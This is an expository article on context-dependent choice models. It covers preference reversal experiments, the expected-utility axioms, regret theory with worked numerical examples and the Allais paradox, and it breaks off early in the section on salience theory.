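# Regret theory, salience theory and other formal models of context-dependent preference

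## Preference reversals and the axioms they break

Models of context-dependent preference are formal theories of choice in which the value of an option depends partly on the option it is compared with, the other options available, or how the question is worded. Economists and psychologists built them to explain choices that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, rules out. In that theory, an agent assigns each possible outcome a numerical utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Two of the best-known alternatives are regret theory and salience theory. In regret theory, people compare what two options would pay in the same circumstances and dislike ending up with the worse one. In salience theory, people focus on the sharpest contrasts between payoffs and so give them more weight than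 their probability warrants.

Much of the argument over these models began with the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected.

### The experiments of 1971 and 1979

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce preference reversals. They already had evidence that people choose between gambles mainly by the probabilities but price them mainly by the amount to win. If so, it should be possible to construct pairs in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Each of their pairs had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "dollar bet", with a lower probability of a large one. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The dollar bet gave a 33% chance of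 winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost exactly the same on average.

Subjects first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. The last two columns below show the share of choices that the prices contradicted.

| Experiment | Subjects | Price asked for | Stakes | Chose P bet, priced dollar bet higher | Chose dollar bet, priced P bet higher |
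|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | lowest selling price | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | highest buying price | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | lowest selling price | real | 56% | 11% |

The asymmetry matters more than the raw rates, because errors should produce reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether error alone could generate their numbers. They assumed that each answer starts from one true ranking, which favours the P bet with probability p, and that people misreport it at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed proportions then fix the value of p(1 − p), which came out between 0.270 and 0.315 in the three experiments. This error model therefore cannot explain the results, since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25 for any probability p.

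The subjects were not indifferent either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others. In the third experiment, the experimenter tried to rule out carelessness by taking each subject through the pairs three times, reminding him of his earlier answers, urging him to reconsider, and then playing the bets on a roulette wheel for money.

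In the second experiment, buying prices could disagree with choices without violating expected utility theory, because a person who buys a bet has the price deducted from every outcome. The theory does not allow this disagreement for selling prices, and the predicted reversals were most common with selling prices.

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that reversals persisted when subjects answered for real money, in experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Reversals were even more frequent among these subjects than among those without monetary incentives, although that comparison depends on how one measures a reversal. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, list several further experiments from the following decade,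 all of which found the same asymmetry.

### From a reversal to a cycle

An example with three options shows the logical problem. A subject holds a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the number determines what each option pays. Each block of tickets is a state, one of the mutually exclusive ways the uncertainty can turn out.

| | Tickets 1–30 (probability 0.30) | Tickets 31–60 (probability 0.30) | Tickets 61–100 (probability 0.40) | Average payoff |
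|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 | £5.40 |
| Likely bet | £8 | £8 | £0 | £4.80 |
| Sure sum | £4.30 | £4.30 | £4.30 | £4.30 |

The long shot and the likely bet come from the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, who set the sure sum slightly lower, at £4. The long shot serves as the dollar bet and the likely bet as the P bet.

Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but her lowest selling price is £4.60 for the long shot and £4.00 for the likely bet. If she is indifferent between each gamble and its price, and prefers more money to less, then she prefers the long shot to £4.30 and £4.30 to the likely bet. Since she also chose the likely bet over the long shot, her preferences form a cycle. The same is true for any other sum between her two prices.

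A trader can use such preferences as a money pump. The trader sells her the long shot for £4.60, swaps it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for £4.00. She again holds neither gamble but is 60p poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this argument on their own subjects. They interviewed eleven of the fourteen subjects from their third experiment and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after the experimenter explained the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic were reluctant to call the behaviour irrational, because rough methods of pricing save effort and are seldom exploited outside the laboratory.

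### The axioms

Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B for "A is strictly better" and A ~ B for indifference. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, lists the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed under expected utility in the 1940s:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The agent can compare everything with everything.
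2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some probability p, B ~ pA + (1 − p)C. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in the middle.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

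Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. Suppose someone prefers the sure sum to the likely bet. Now suppose a coin is tossed first, and she gets nothing if it lands tails, whichever option she picked. Her options are now a 0.50 chance of £4.30 and a 0.30 chance of £8, and independence requires her to still prefer the first. She might well change her mind, because the first option is no longer certain. Several alternatives to expected utility drop independence for this sort of reason but keep transitivity. One is rank-dependent utility, in which the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the gamble's outcomes.

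The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is closely related, but is stated for states instead of probabilities. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the name for an informal idea behind two of his postulates. The relevant postulate here, P2, concerns options that pay the same in some states. Let fEh be the option that pays what f pays if event E happens and what h pays if it does not. Under P2, fEh ≿ gEh exactly when fEk ≿ gEk, for any h and k. In the table, the long shot and the likely bet both pay nothing on tickets 61–100. If both paid £5 on those tickets instead, P2 would require anyone who preferred the likely bet to keep preferring it.

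What do axioms of this kind buy? A representation theorem is a proof that choices obeying given axioms are exactly those that some formula describes. The simplest case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015): over a finite set of options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if one can assign each option a number u so that A ≿ B whenever u(A) ≥ u(B), and only then. Those numbers carry nothing but an order. With continuity and independence added, von Neumann and Morgenstern could prove something stronger, namely that the agent ranks gambles by

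U(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The function u is then fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Nobody needs to do this sum in her head. The theorem concerns only the pattern of her preferences.

The formula shows why such an agent cannot reverse her preference. Set u(£0) = 0 and u(£18) = 1, and suppose she is indifferent between £8 for certain and a 0.6 chance of £18, so that u(£8) = 0.6. The likely bet then has expected utility 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the long shot 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so she chooses the likely bet. Her price for each bet is the sum of money she finds exactly as good, and the utility of that sum equals the bet's expected utility. She must therefore also put a higher price on the likely bet.

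Menu independence, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is a different requirement despite the similar name. A menu is the set of options on offer, and adding or removing a third option must not change how a person ranks the other two. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state the requirement in terms of choices. Let c(S) be the option a person picks from menu S. If S is part of a larger menu T and c(T) is in S, then c(S) = c(T). In other words, she picks the same option from the smaller menu as from the larger one, provided it is still available. When a person picks one option from every possible menu, her picks fit a single preference ranking if and only if they satisfy this condition.

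Someone with the cycle above cannot satisfy this condition. If she chooses the likely bet from all three options, she will switch to the sure sum when the long shot is withdrawn, even though she had not chosen the long shot. A similar switch occurs whichever option she chooses first, because each one loses to one of the others in a pairwise choice.

### What a reversal is evidence of

All of this assumed that prices reveal preferences. The dispute over reversals is about whether they do, and researchers who answer differently blame different axioms.

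On one interpretation, the prices people state reflect what the gambles are worth to them and their preferences are cyclic, so transitivity is the axiom to give up. Loomes and Sugden argued for this in 1983 because regret theory allows cycles and, for gambles arranged as in the table, allows only those that produce the common kind of reversal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic held that people use different mental processes to price bets and to choose between them. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. The error is small for a P bet, which needs little adjustment, and large for a dollar bet; selling prices for dollar bets in the first experiment averaged 3.56 dollars above expected value. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The results for the 49 pairs in the second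 experiment support this account fairly well. The more the dollar bet's possible loss exceeded the P bet's, the more people chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), while prices did not vary with it. The ratio of the two winning amounts correlated at 0.55 with the number of people who priced the dollar bet higher, but at −0.03 with the number who chose the P bet. If this account is right, there may be no single preference order for transitivity to apply to.

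Some economists later suspected that the payment procedure was producing the reversals. Experimenters who want honest selling prices often use a method devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The subject names her lowest price and a random device generates an offer. She receives the offer if it is at least as high as her price, and plays the gamble if it is lower. Suppose the long shot is worth £4.60 to her and she names £4.00. The lower price makes a difference only if the offer falls between the two, say at £4.30, in which case she sells the gamble for less than it is worth to her. She therefore does best to name her true price. But this argument ignores all other offers, which is legitimate only under the independence axiom. Without that axiom, she may care about the whole distribution of outcomes that her price creates, and the best price to name may not be the true one.

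Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that transitive preferences can produce a reversal. They proved that the procedure used in the experiments that had found reversals elicits a subject's true cash values if and only if her preferences are linear in the probabilities, as they are in expected utility. Segal (1988) reached a similar conclusion by assuming that subjects replace the second stage of the procedure, the gamble, with the sum they find equally good, rather than multiplying out the probabilities of the offer and the gamble. Holt (1986) examined another feature of the experiments, the practice of paying subjects for one randomly drawn task. A subject who treats the whole session as one large gamble may, if her preferences violate independence, choose differently than she would if she faced that choice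 alone.

These arguments established that a reversal is not by itself proof of intransitivity, but they are weaker as an explanation of the pattern. Karni and Safra gave a numerical example that runs in the usual direction but, as Loomes and colleagues observe, no general reason why reversals should favour that direction. The first two experiments of 1971 also paid nothing that depended on the answers, and the first had the highest reversal rate of all. Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, still found many inconsistent answers in a design meant to avoid the objection. Payment schemes remain a concern, however. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that people choose a risky gamble over a sure payment more often when the choice is part of a list of similar ones, and they attribute this to the interaction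 that Karni and Safra described.

### Three things "context" can mean

"Context" can mean the option that another is compared with, the menu of available options, or the wording of the choice. A model may let preferences depend on one of these but not the others.

The first is the other option in a pair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speed stands out when someone compares car A with car B, safety when she compares B with C, and beauty when she compares A with C. Each comparison is sensible, but the resulting preferences can form a cycle. With gambles, the other option can matter because of how the two bets' payoffs line up. If the long shot's £18 moves from tickets 1–30 to tickets 71–100, its odds stay the same, but it now wins only when the likely bet pays nothing. This doesn't change either bet's expected utility. Economists call a preference's response to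 such a change correlation sensitivity.

Menu effects need at least three options. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. The traveller may choose hotel C over hotel A when only those two are available, but choose A when hotel B is added, because B rules out C and the second rule then favours A over B.

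Wording includes everything about the presentation that leaves the options themselves unchanged. Someone who takes the first satisfactory item on a list will choose differently when the list is reversed. On Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, wording also includes the switch from "which would you rather play?" to "what is your lowest price?" In one of their interviews, a student had picked the P bet over the dollar bet all three times, but had priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the dollar bet at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

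Asking subjects to price a bet not only changes the wording of the question but also removes the other bet from the comparison. Another subject, M. K., explained his reversal by saying that the dollar bet's worth to him had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

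## Regret theory

The central idea of regret theory is that an option's value depends partly on what the rejected option would have paid in the same state. M. K. came close to this idea when he explained his reversal by saying that the dollar bet was worth something different when he looked at it alone. David Bell, Peter Fishburn, and Graham Loomes with Robert Sugden each published a version of the theory in 1982. Bell treated regret as a second part of the outcome, alongside money. Fishburn worked out the mathematics of a measurable preference that need not be transitive. Economists have mostly used Loomes and Sugden's version.

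Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, recalls that the three versions of regret theory arose independently, and that he and Loomes learned of the other two only late in writing their own. Before they began, Loomes had asked him why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality, and Sugden replied that he saw no real justification for it. In 1951 Savage had proposed minimising the greatest regret one might suffer, a rule that was internally consistent but could produce cycles in pairwise choice. Loomes later read the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on risky choice, and sketched a new explanation of many of their results with regret as its key idea.

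### The rule for two options

The theory starts from the pleasure that a sum of money x would give someone who received it without having chosen anything, as with an unexpected gift. Loomes and Sugden called this choiceless utility and wrote it C(x). Now suppose she picks option A, which pays her a, when option B would have paid b. She gets C(a) from the money and a further amount R(C(a) − C(b)) from the comparison. This amount is positive if she did better than she would have done with B, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing, and negative if she did worse, which is regret. Had she picked B, her total would have been C(b) + R(C(b) − C(a)). Writing d for C(a) − C(b), the advantage of having picked A in this state is

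Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

Before the draw she does not know which state will come about, so she multiplies the advantage in each state by the state's probability and adds up the products. A is at least as good as B exactly when

p₁Q(C(a₁) − C(b₁)) + … + pₙQ(C(aₙ) − C(bₙ)) ≥ 0.

The function Q is odd, so Q(−d) = −Q(d), because any advantage of A over B in a state is an equal disadvantage of B relative to A. If the person feels no regret, R is zero and Q(d) = d. The sum is then the difference between two expected utilities, with C as the utility function. If R is any straight line through zero, Q is too, and the sum is proportional to that difference. A person can therefore feel a great deal of regret and still choose as expected utility theory requires, provided that her regret grows in proportion to what she missed.

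Loomes and Sugden's explanations depend on regret growing more than proportionally with d, the gap between what a person got and what she could have had. They took Q to be convex for gains, so that it gets steeper as d increases. Because Q is odd, it also gets steeper as losses grow. Doubling the gap therefore more than doubles its effect on her choice. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, note that this property is often called regret aversion, although one might also want to avoid proportional regret. The property adds a special aversion to large regrets.

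### The three options

The rule produces a cycle among the long shot, the likely bet and the sure sum if, for example, C(x) = x^0.8 and Q(d) = d^1.5 for positive d. The exponents are only for illustration, but Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue also used a power function for Q when they measured regret in 2010. The choiceless utilities are then 10.10 for £18, 5.28 for £8, 3.21 for £4.30 and 0 for nothing. The long shot pays £18 on tickets 1–30, the likely bet pays £8 on tickets 1–60, and the sure sum pays £4.30 on every ticket.

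When the likely bet is compared with the long shot, tickets 1–30 count against the likely bet, because she would get £8 and miss out on £18. The difference in choiceless utility is −4.82, which Q turns into −10.58. Multiplying by 0.30 gives a contribution of −3.17. The table gives each block's contribution to each comparison.

| Comparison | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Margin |
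|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet over long shot | −3.17 | +3.64 | 0 | +0.46 |
| Long shot over sure sum | +5.42 | −1.73 | −2.30 | +1.39 |
| Sure sum over likely bet | −0.89 | −0.89 | +2.30 | +0.52 |

All three margins are positive, so she prefers the likely bet to the long shot, the long shot to the sure sum, and the sure sum to the likely bet.

An expected utility maximizer with the same C would rank the sure sum first (3.21), the likely bet second (3.17) and the long shot last (3.03). Regret aversion therefore changes only the pairwise choice between the long shot and the sure sum. That comparison contains the widest gap, between winning £18 and having settled for £4.30, and a convex Q magnifies wide gaps most.

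The same functions determine her prices. Her price for a bet is the certain sum whose margin over the bet is zero. This is £5.06 for the long shot and £3.94 for the likely bet. She chooses the likely bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, which is the common preference reversal. On this account, neither answer is a mistake. She compares the bets with each other when choosing and compares each with a sum of money when pricing, and these comparisons bring different regrets.

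### Why the cycle runs only one way

For options arranged like these three, regret aversion allows the cycle that matches the preference reversal but rules out the opposite cycle. This makes it a stronger explanation than a theory that allowed every cycle, which would have explained the opposite pattern just as well.

The proof uses the fact that if Q is strictly convex for gains and Q(0) = 0, then Q(x + y) > Q(x) + Q(y) for any positive x and y, a property called superadditivity. Between 0 and x + y, the curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so Q(x) is less than the fraction x/(x + y) of Q(x + y), and Q(y) is less than the fraction y/(x + y) of it.

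Now write a, b and c for the choiceless utilities of £18, £8 and £4.30, set C(0) = 0, and add up the three margins in the table. On tickets 61–100 the terms cancel, because the sure sum's advantage over the likely bet there equals its advantage over the long shot, and the two enter with opposite signs. What remains is

0.3[Q(a − c) − Q(a − b) − Q(b − c)] + 0.3[Q(b) − Q(b − c) − Q(c)].

The gap a − c is the sum of a − b and b − c, so the first bracket is positive by superadditivity. The gap b is the sum of b − c and c, so the second bracket is also positive. The three margins therefore add up to more than zero (2.38 with the functions above). In the opposite cycle, she would prefer the long shot to the likely bet, the likely bet to the sure sum and the sure sum to the long shot. All three margins would then be negative, which is impossible because their sum is positive.

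The result does not depend on the exponents, and it holds for any sure sum between £0 and £8. Cycles need not occur, since a person with a nearly straight Q may well rank the three options in an ordinary order. But if regret is the cause, any cycles that do occur should all run in one direction. Experimenters can test this by counting cycles, as Loomes and Sugden set out to do from 1984. Sugden credits a visit in 1983 from Sarah Lichtenstein, who thought they were armchair economists playing with psychological ideas.

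### What the theory keeps and what it gives up

Regret theory satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options pay the same in some state, that state contributes Q(0) = 0 to the sum, whatever the common payoff is. If the long shot and the likely bet both paid £5 on tickets 61–100 instead of nothing, the margin in favour of the likely bet would still be 0.46. Each state is weighted by its actual probability, unlike in rank-dependent utility. If one option pays at least as much as another in every state, and more in some state, every term in the sum favours it or is zero, so the decision-maker will choose it.

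In regret theory, preferences need not be transitive, and two gambles that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities need not be equally good. Suppose there are three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £18 | £8 | £0 |
| Y | £0 | £18 | £8 |
| Z | £8 | £0 | £18 |

Each option offers a one-in-three chance of each prize, so an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between them. With the functions above, the regret-averse chooser prefers X to Y by a margin of 3.13. X beats Y by £18 in one state and loses by £10 and £8 in the other two, and she gives the one large gap more weight than the two smaller ones combined. By the same reasoning, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Adding £1 to each of Y's payoffs reduces the margin to 0.46, but she still prefers X. Her choice now violates stochastic dominance, because Y offers the same chances of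 prizes that are each £1 larger.

Giving up equal treatment follows from giving up transitivity. Exchanging X's payoffs in states 1 and 3 produces an option that pays £0, £8 and £18 in states 1, 2 and 3. She is indifferent between this option and X, because the advantage in one state exactly offsets the disadvantage in the other. Exchanging the new option's payoffs in states 2 and 3 produces Y, and again she is indifferent between the two. Yet she prefers X to Y, which is possible only because her preferences need not be transitive.

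Correlation sensitivity works the same way in the running example. If the long shot's £18 is moved to tickets 71–100, where the likely bet pays nothing, she compares £18 with nothing, and her preference reverses. She now chooses the long shot over the likely bet by a margin of 2.35. Her comparisons with the sure sum do not change, because the sure sum pays the same on every ticket. She therefore ranks the long shot above the sure sum and the sure sum above the likely bet, so the cycle disappears although no option's odds have changed.

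### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function allows this pattern under expected utility theory, because the two choices differ only in a part that both options share, which is an 89% chance of $1 million in the first choice and an 89% chance of nothing in the second.

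| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% gamble | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% gamble | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Because regret theory keeps the sure-thing principle, it cannot explain the paradox if a single ticket decides both gambles in the second choice, as in the table. Tickets 12–100 then drop out of both choices, and a regret-averse person who takes the certain million must also take the 11% gamble. But the theory can explain the paradox if people imagine two separate draws, as they may when they see only the odds, which is how the problem is usually presented. The theory then treats each pair of possible results as a state of its own, whose probability is the product of the two separate probabilities.

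The coin toss that illustrated the independence axiom turned the sure sum and the likely bet into a 0.50 chance of £4.30 and a 0.30 chance of £8. If the same toss governs both gambles, every term is halved and the regret-averse chooser still prefers the first, by 0.26. If the gambles depend on separate draws, she may win nothing in a state where the other gamble would have paid £8, and she now prefers the 0.30 chance of £8, by 0.25. This reversal is known as the common ratio effect, and expected utility theory rules it out whether the draws are shared or separate. Herweg and Müller point out that in regret theory such effects come from how the outcomes of the two gambles are paired, not from any distortion of the probabilities.

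Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, work out what the Allais pattern requires when the gambles are independent. Write Q₁₀ for the strength of the comparison between $1 million and nothing, Q₅₁ for that between $5 million and $1 million, and Q₅₀ for that between $5 million and nothing. The certain million beats the mixed gamble when

0.01Q₁₀ > 0.10Q₅₁,

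and the 10% gamble beats the 11% gamble when

0.089Q₅₀ + 0.011Q₅₁ > 0.099Q₁₀.

The 0.089, for instance, is the 10% chance of $5 million times the 89% chance that the other gamble pays nothing. Together the two inequalities imply Q₅₀ > Q₁₀ + Q₅₁, which is superadditivity again. The gap between $5 million and nothing must matter more to the person than the gap between $5 million and $1 million plus the gap between $1 million and nothing.

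Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan call superadditivity and the first inequality necessary and sufficient for the paradox, but one more condition is needed. The margin by which she prefers the certain million must also be smaller than 0.089 times the excess of Q₅₀ over Q₁₀ + Q₅₁. If her preference for the certain million is too strong, she will take the 11% gamble too, and there is no paradox.

Numbers that meet all the conditions are easy to find. One example sets the choiceless utility of nothing at 0, of $1 million at 1 and of $5 million at 1.2, and keeps Q(d) = d^1.5. An expected utility maximizer with these utilities takes the mixed gamble (1.01 against 1.00) and the 10% gamble (0.12 against 0.11). The regret-averse person also takes the 10% gamble, by a margin of 0.019. But she prefers the certain million to the mixed gamble by 0.001, because Q gives disproportionate weight to the large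 regret she would feel if she gave up the million and drew the one ticket that pays nothing.

When experimenters lay the gambles out in matching columns, most subjects choose consistently with expected utility. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan assume that the gambles remain independent in this layout, and so infer that these subjects were not using regret theory. If subjects instead treat each column as a single shared state, the 1982 version of regret theory predicts this consistency, and the result supports it.

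### The general form and its axioms

In the rule of 1982, only the difference between two choiceless utilities matters. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), dropped this restriction. Let M(x, y) be the utility of getting x and missing y, with no assumption about how the two combine, and define

Ψ(x, y) = M(x, y) − M(y, x).

A is then at least as good as B exactly when the probability-weighted sum of Ψ(a, b) over the states is at least zero. By construction, Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x). This property is called skew-symmetry and serves the same purpose as the oddness of Q. The older rule is the special case Ψ(x, y) = Q(C(x) − C(y)).

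Herweg and Müller list the three conditions that Loomes and Sugden placed on Ψ:

1. Ordering of pure consequences: Ψ(x, y) ≥ 0 exactly when x ≥ y. Getting the larger sum and missing the smaller is better than the reverse.
2. Increasingness: Ψ(x, z) ≥ Ψ(y, z) exactly when x ≥ y. Against any given forgone sum, more money is better.
3. Convexity: if x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). A large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up.

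For sums of money, increasingness follows from the other two conditions. The proof about one-way cycles uses only the third condition, convexity, since each bracket in it is an instance of that condition. The proof therefore holds unchanged for the general form.

Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993), which extends work by Fishburn, sets out the axioms a person's preferences must satisfy for the general form of the theory, with some Ψ, to describe them. For choices between two options, the axioms resemble those from which Savage derived expected utility, but without transitivity. To make up for its absence, Sugden had to strengthen some of Savage's other axioms and adopt a new definition of when one event is as probable as another. He then extended the axioms to larger menus by letting the preference between two options depend on what else is available.

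Diecidue and Somasundaram (2017), in *Regret theory*, supply axioms for the narrower form with C and Q. Their central axiom, trade-off consistency, links the theory to a way of measuring it in a single person, and their representation separates her utility for money from her sensitivity to regret. They conclude that regret theory departs from expected utility only by relaxing transitivity. The example with X, Y and Z is consistent with this, since the chooser treats gambles with equal odds unequally, which she could not do if her preferences were transitive.

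### Regret without cycles

Could someone be sensitive to regret in an interesting way and still have transitive preferences? Under the rule that adds up probability-weighted regrets, she could not, and the three-state example shows why. Replace the prizes with any sums x, y and z, so that X pays (x, y, z), Y pays (z, x, y) and Z pays (y, z, x). Her margin for X over Y is one third of

Ψ(x, z) + Ψ(y, x) + Ψ(z, y),

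and her margins for Y over Z and for Z over X contain the same three terms in a different order. If the total is positive, her preferences form a cycle. If it is negative, they form the opposite cycle. Transitivity therefore requires the total to be zero for every three sums, which means that Ψ(x, z) = Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). Now set y = £0 and define u(x) as Ψ(x, £0). It follows that Ψ(x, z) = u(x) − u(z), and the regret rule has turned into expected utility.

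Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) showed in *Transitive regret* that if a person's preferences are based on regret and are transitive, she chooses as an expected utility maximizer would, even if she does not simply add up her regrets across states. She can evaluate the whole list of regrets and rejoicings, with their probabilities, in almost any way, as long as more rejoicing is better. Regret can thus explain choices that expected utility rules out only if it also produces intransitivity somewhere. It therefore cannot be the psychological basis for rank-dependent utility or any other transitive alternative to expected utility, at least when the person compares outcomes state by state.

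Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found an error in a step of the proof. The step was meant to show that a person who chooses by regret, and whose preferences are transitive and continuous, is indifferent between options that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In their counterexamples, no option is at least as good as any option, including itself. These preferences meet the step's stated assumptions, but the conclusion fails. They violate completeness, which the main theorem assumes but the step omitted, so the step needed another assumption. The paper gives no example of a regret-based chooser who has complete, transitive preferences and departs from expected utility.

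Bikhchandani and Segal (2018), in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*, proved that under the additive rule one cycle implies cycles in the neighbourhood of every option. For example, suppose three copies of any investment or insurance policy differ only in states with a small total probability, where they pay the amounts in X, Y and Z respectively. Everything the copies have in common cancels out, so her preferences over them form a cycle.

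Bikhchandani and Segal think this is a reason for caution about what laboratory cycles prove. The gap between £8 and nothing could plausibly feel larger than the gaps from £8 to £4 and from £4 to nothing combined, because the smaller gaps may hardly register. This is less plausible with £8,000, £4,000 and nothing, where each gap is large enough to hurt. The power functions used above do not capture this difference, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand produces the same cycle. Without the additive rule, preferences can be intransitive among options that are close together and transitive among options that are far apart, or the other way round. Experiments with small prizes would then be weak evidence of how people choose a pension.

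The 2011 theorem has an exception for independent gambles. A gambler who bets on black at roulette and loses may regret not having played craps. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, find it unnatural that he would compare his loss with each particular roll of dice he never saw. More likely he compares it with the craps game as a whole. If his preferences are transitive, that amounts to comparing it with the certain sum he finds as good as the game. This kind of regret is compatible with several transitive theories other than expected utility, including rank-dependent utility and betweenness preferences, in which a random mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both.

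Even the original comparison of outcome with outcome can be transitive if all the gambles are independent. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that this happens when regret grows exponentially, so that Q(d) is proportional to aᵈ − a⁻ᵈ for some constant a. With a logarithmic utility function, they obtain the Allais pattern without any cycle. But the same person's preferences over X, Y and Z still form a cycle, because the payoffs of these gambles depend on the same three states and so are not independent.

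### Is regret a reason to choose differently?

Sugden later wrote that the idea had appealed to him in 1981 partly because most people can recognise feelings such as regret by introspection, and because these feelings do not seem irrational. He and Loomes did not present their theory as a list of errors. A person who acts on these feelings maximizes the expected value of what she will experience, including how the result compares with what might have been. If she knows that she will feel regret, it is hard to see why she should leave it out when she counts every other pleasure and pain. Her preferences then need not be transitive, because having the likely bet after turning down the long shot is a different experience from having it after turning down the sure sum. The 1987 paper adds that, under the general form of the theory, cyclic pairwise preferences do not lead her into endless trading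 or bankruptcy.

Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker disagreed in a 2015 article that otherwise praised the theory. They argued that regret can be useful when people learn from it. Someone who bought a bad car because she skipped the inspection can learn from her regret. But someone who draws ticket 45 after choosing the long shot knew the odds and the payoffs beforehand, so she learns nothing from the draw about how to choose next time. Her regret is needless self-harm, and letting it shape her choices makes matters worse. At the session where Sugden recounted the theory's history, Wakker described such models as rational theories of irrational behaviour, but said Loomes and Sugden would not agree that the behaviour is irrational.

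The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bleichrodt and Wakker ask whether regret does the decision maker any good, while Loomes and Sugden ask what she should do given that she will feel it. Regret over a fair draw could be like a fear of flying. People who can't talk themselves out of that fear may sensibly take the train, even if they agree that it serves no purpose. But the analogy depends on regret being beyond her control, and she might mind the outcome less if she came to accept that she had nothing to learn from the draw.

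Loomes and Sugden's defence also depends on her finding out what she missed. Marcel Zeelenberg, a psychologist who spoke at the same session, said it is central to regret theory that people learn the outcomes of both the chosen and the rejected option. He compared two Dutch lotteries. In the postcode lottery the winning number is a postcode, so people who did not buy a ticket can still learn that they would have won. Anticipated regret predicted people's expectations of playing more strongly for that lottery than for the ordinary state lottery, with weights of 0.31 and 0.23. If she will never learn how the rejected gamble came out, she has no particular missed payoff to regret, and much less reason to let state-by-state comparisons guide her choice.

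Avoiding regret can be expensive even with full information. Suppose X and Y offer the same payoffs with the same odds. Someone who prefers X to Y even when £1 is added to each of Y's payoffs gives up £1 on average. In Loomes and Sugden's view, she is paying for a smaller chance of regret. Bleichrodt and Wakker would advise her to take the extra £1 and work on how she handles regret.

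## Salience theory

Like regret theory, salience theory gives wide payoff gaps disproportionate influence, but it attributes that influence to attention instead of feeling. In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) describe a "local thinker" who knows the odds but focuses on the states in which the payoffs of the two options contrast most, and gives those states more weight than their probabilities warrant. She is therefore too willing to take a gamble when its best outcome stands out and too cautious when its worst outcome does.

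### Measuring contrast

The theory needs a number for how much a pair of payoffs stands out. Bordalo and colleagues call this number the salience of the state, write it σ(x, y), and require it to have three properties:

1. Ordering: if the interval between x and y lies inside a wider interval between x′ and y′, then σ(x, y) < σ(x′, y′). Stretching a gap at either end makes it more salient.
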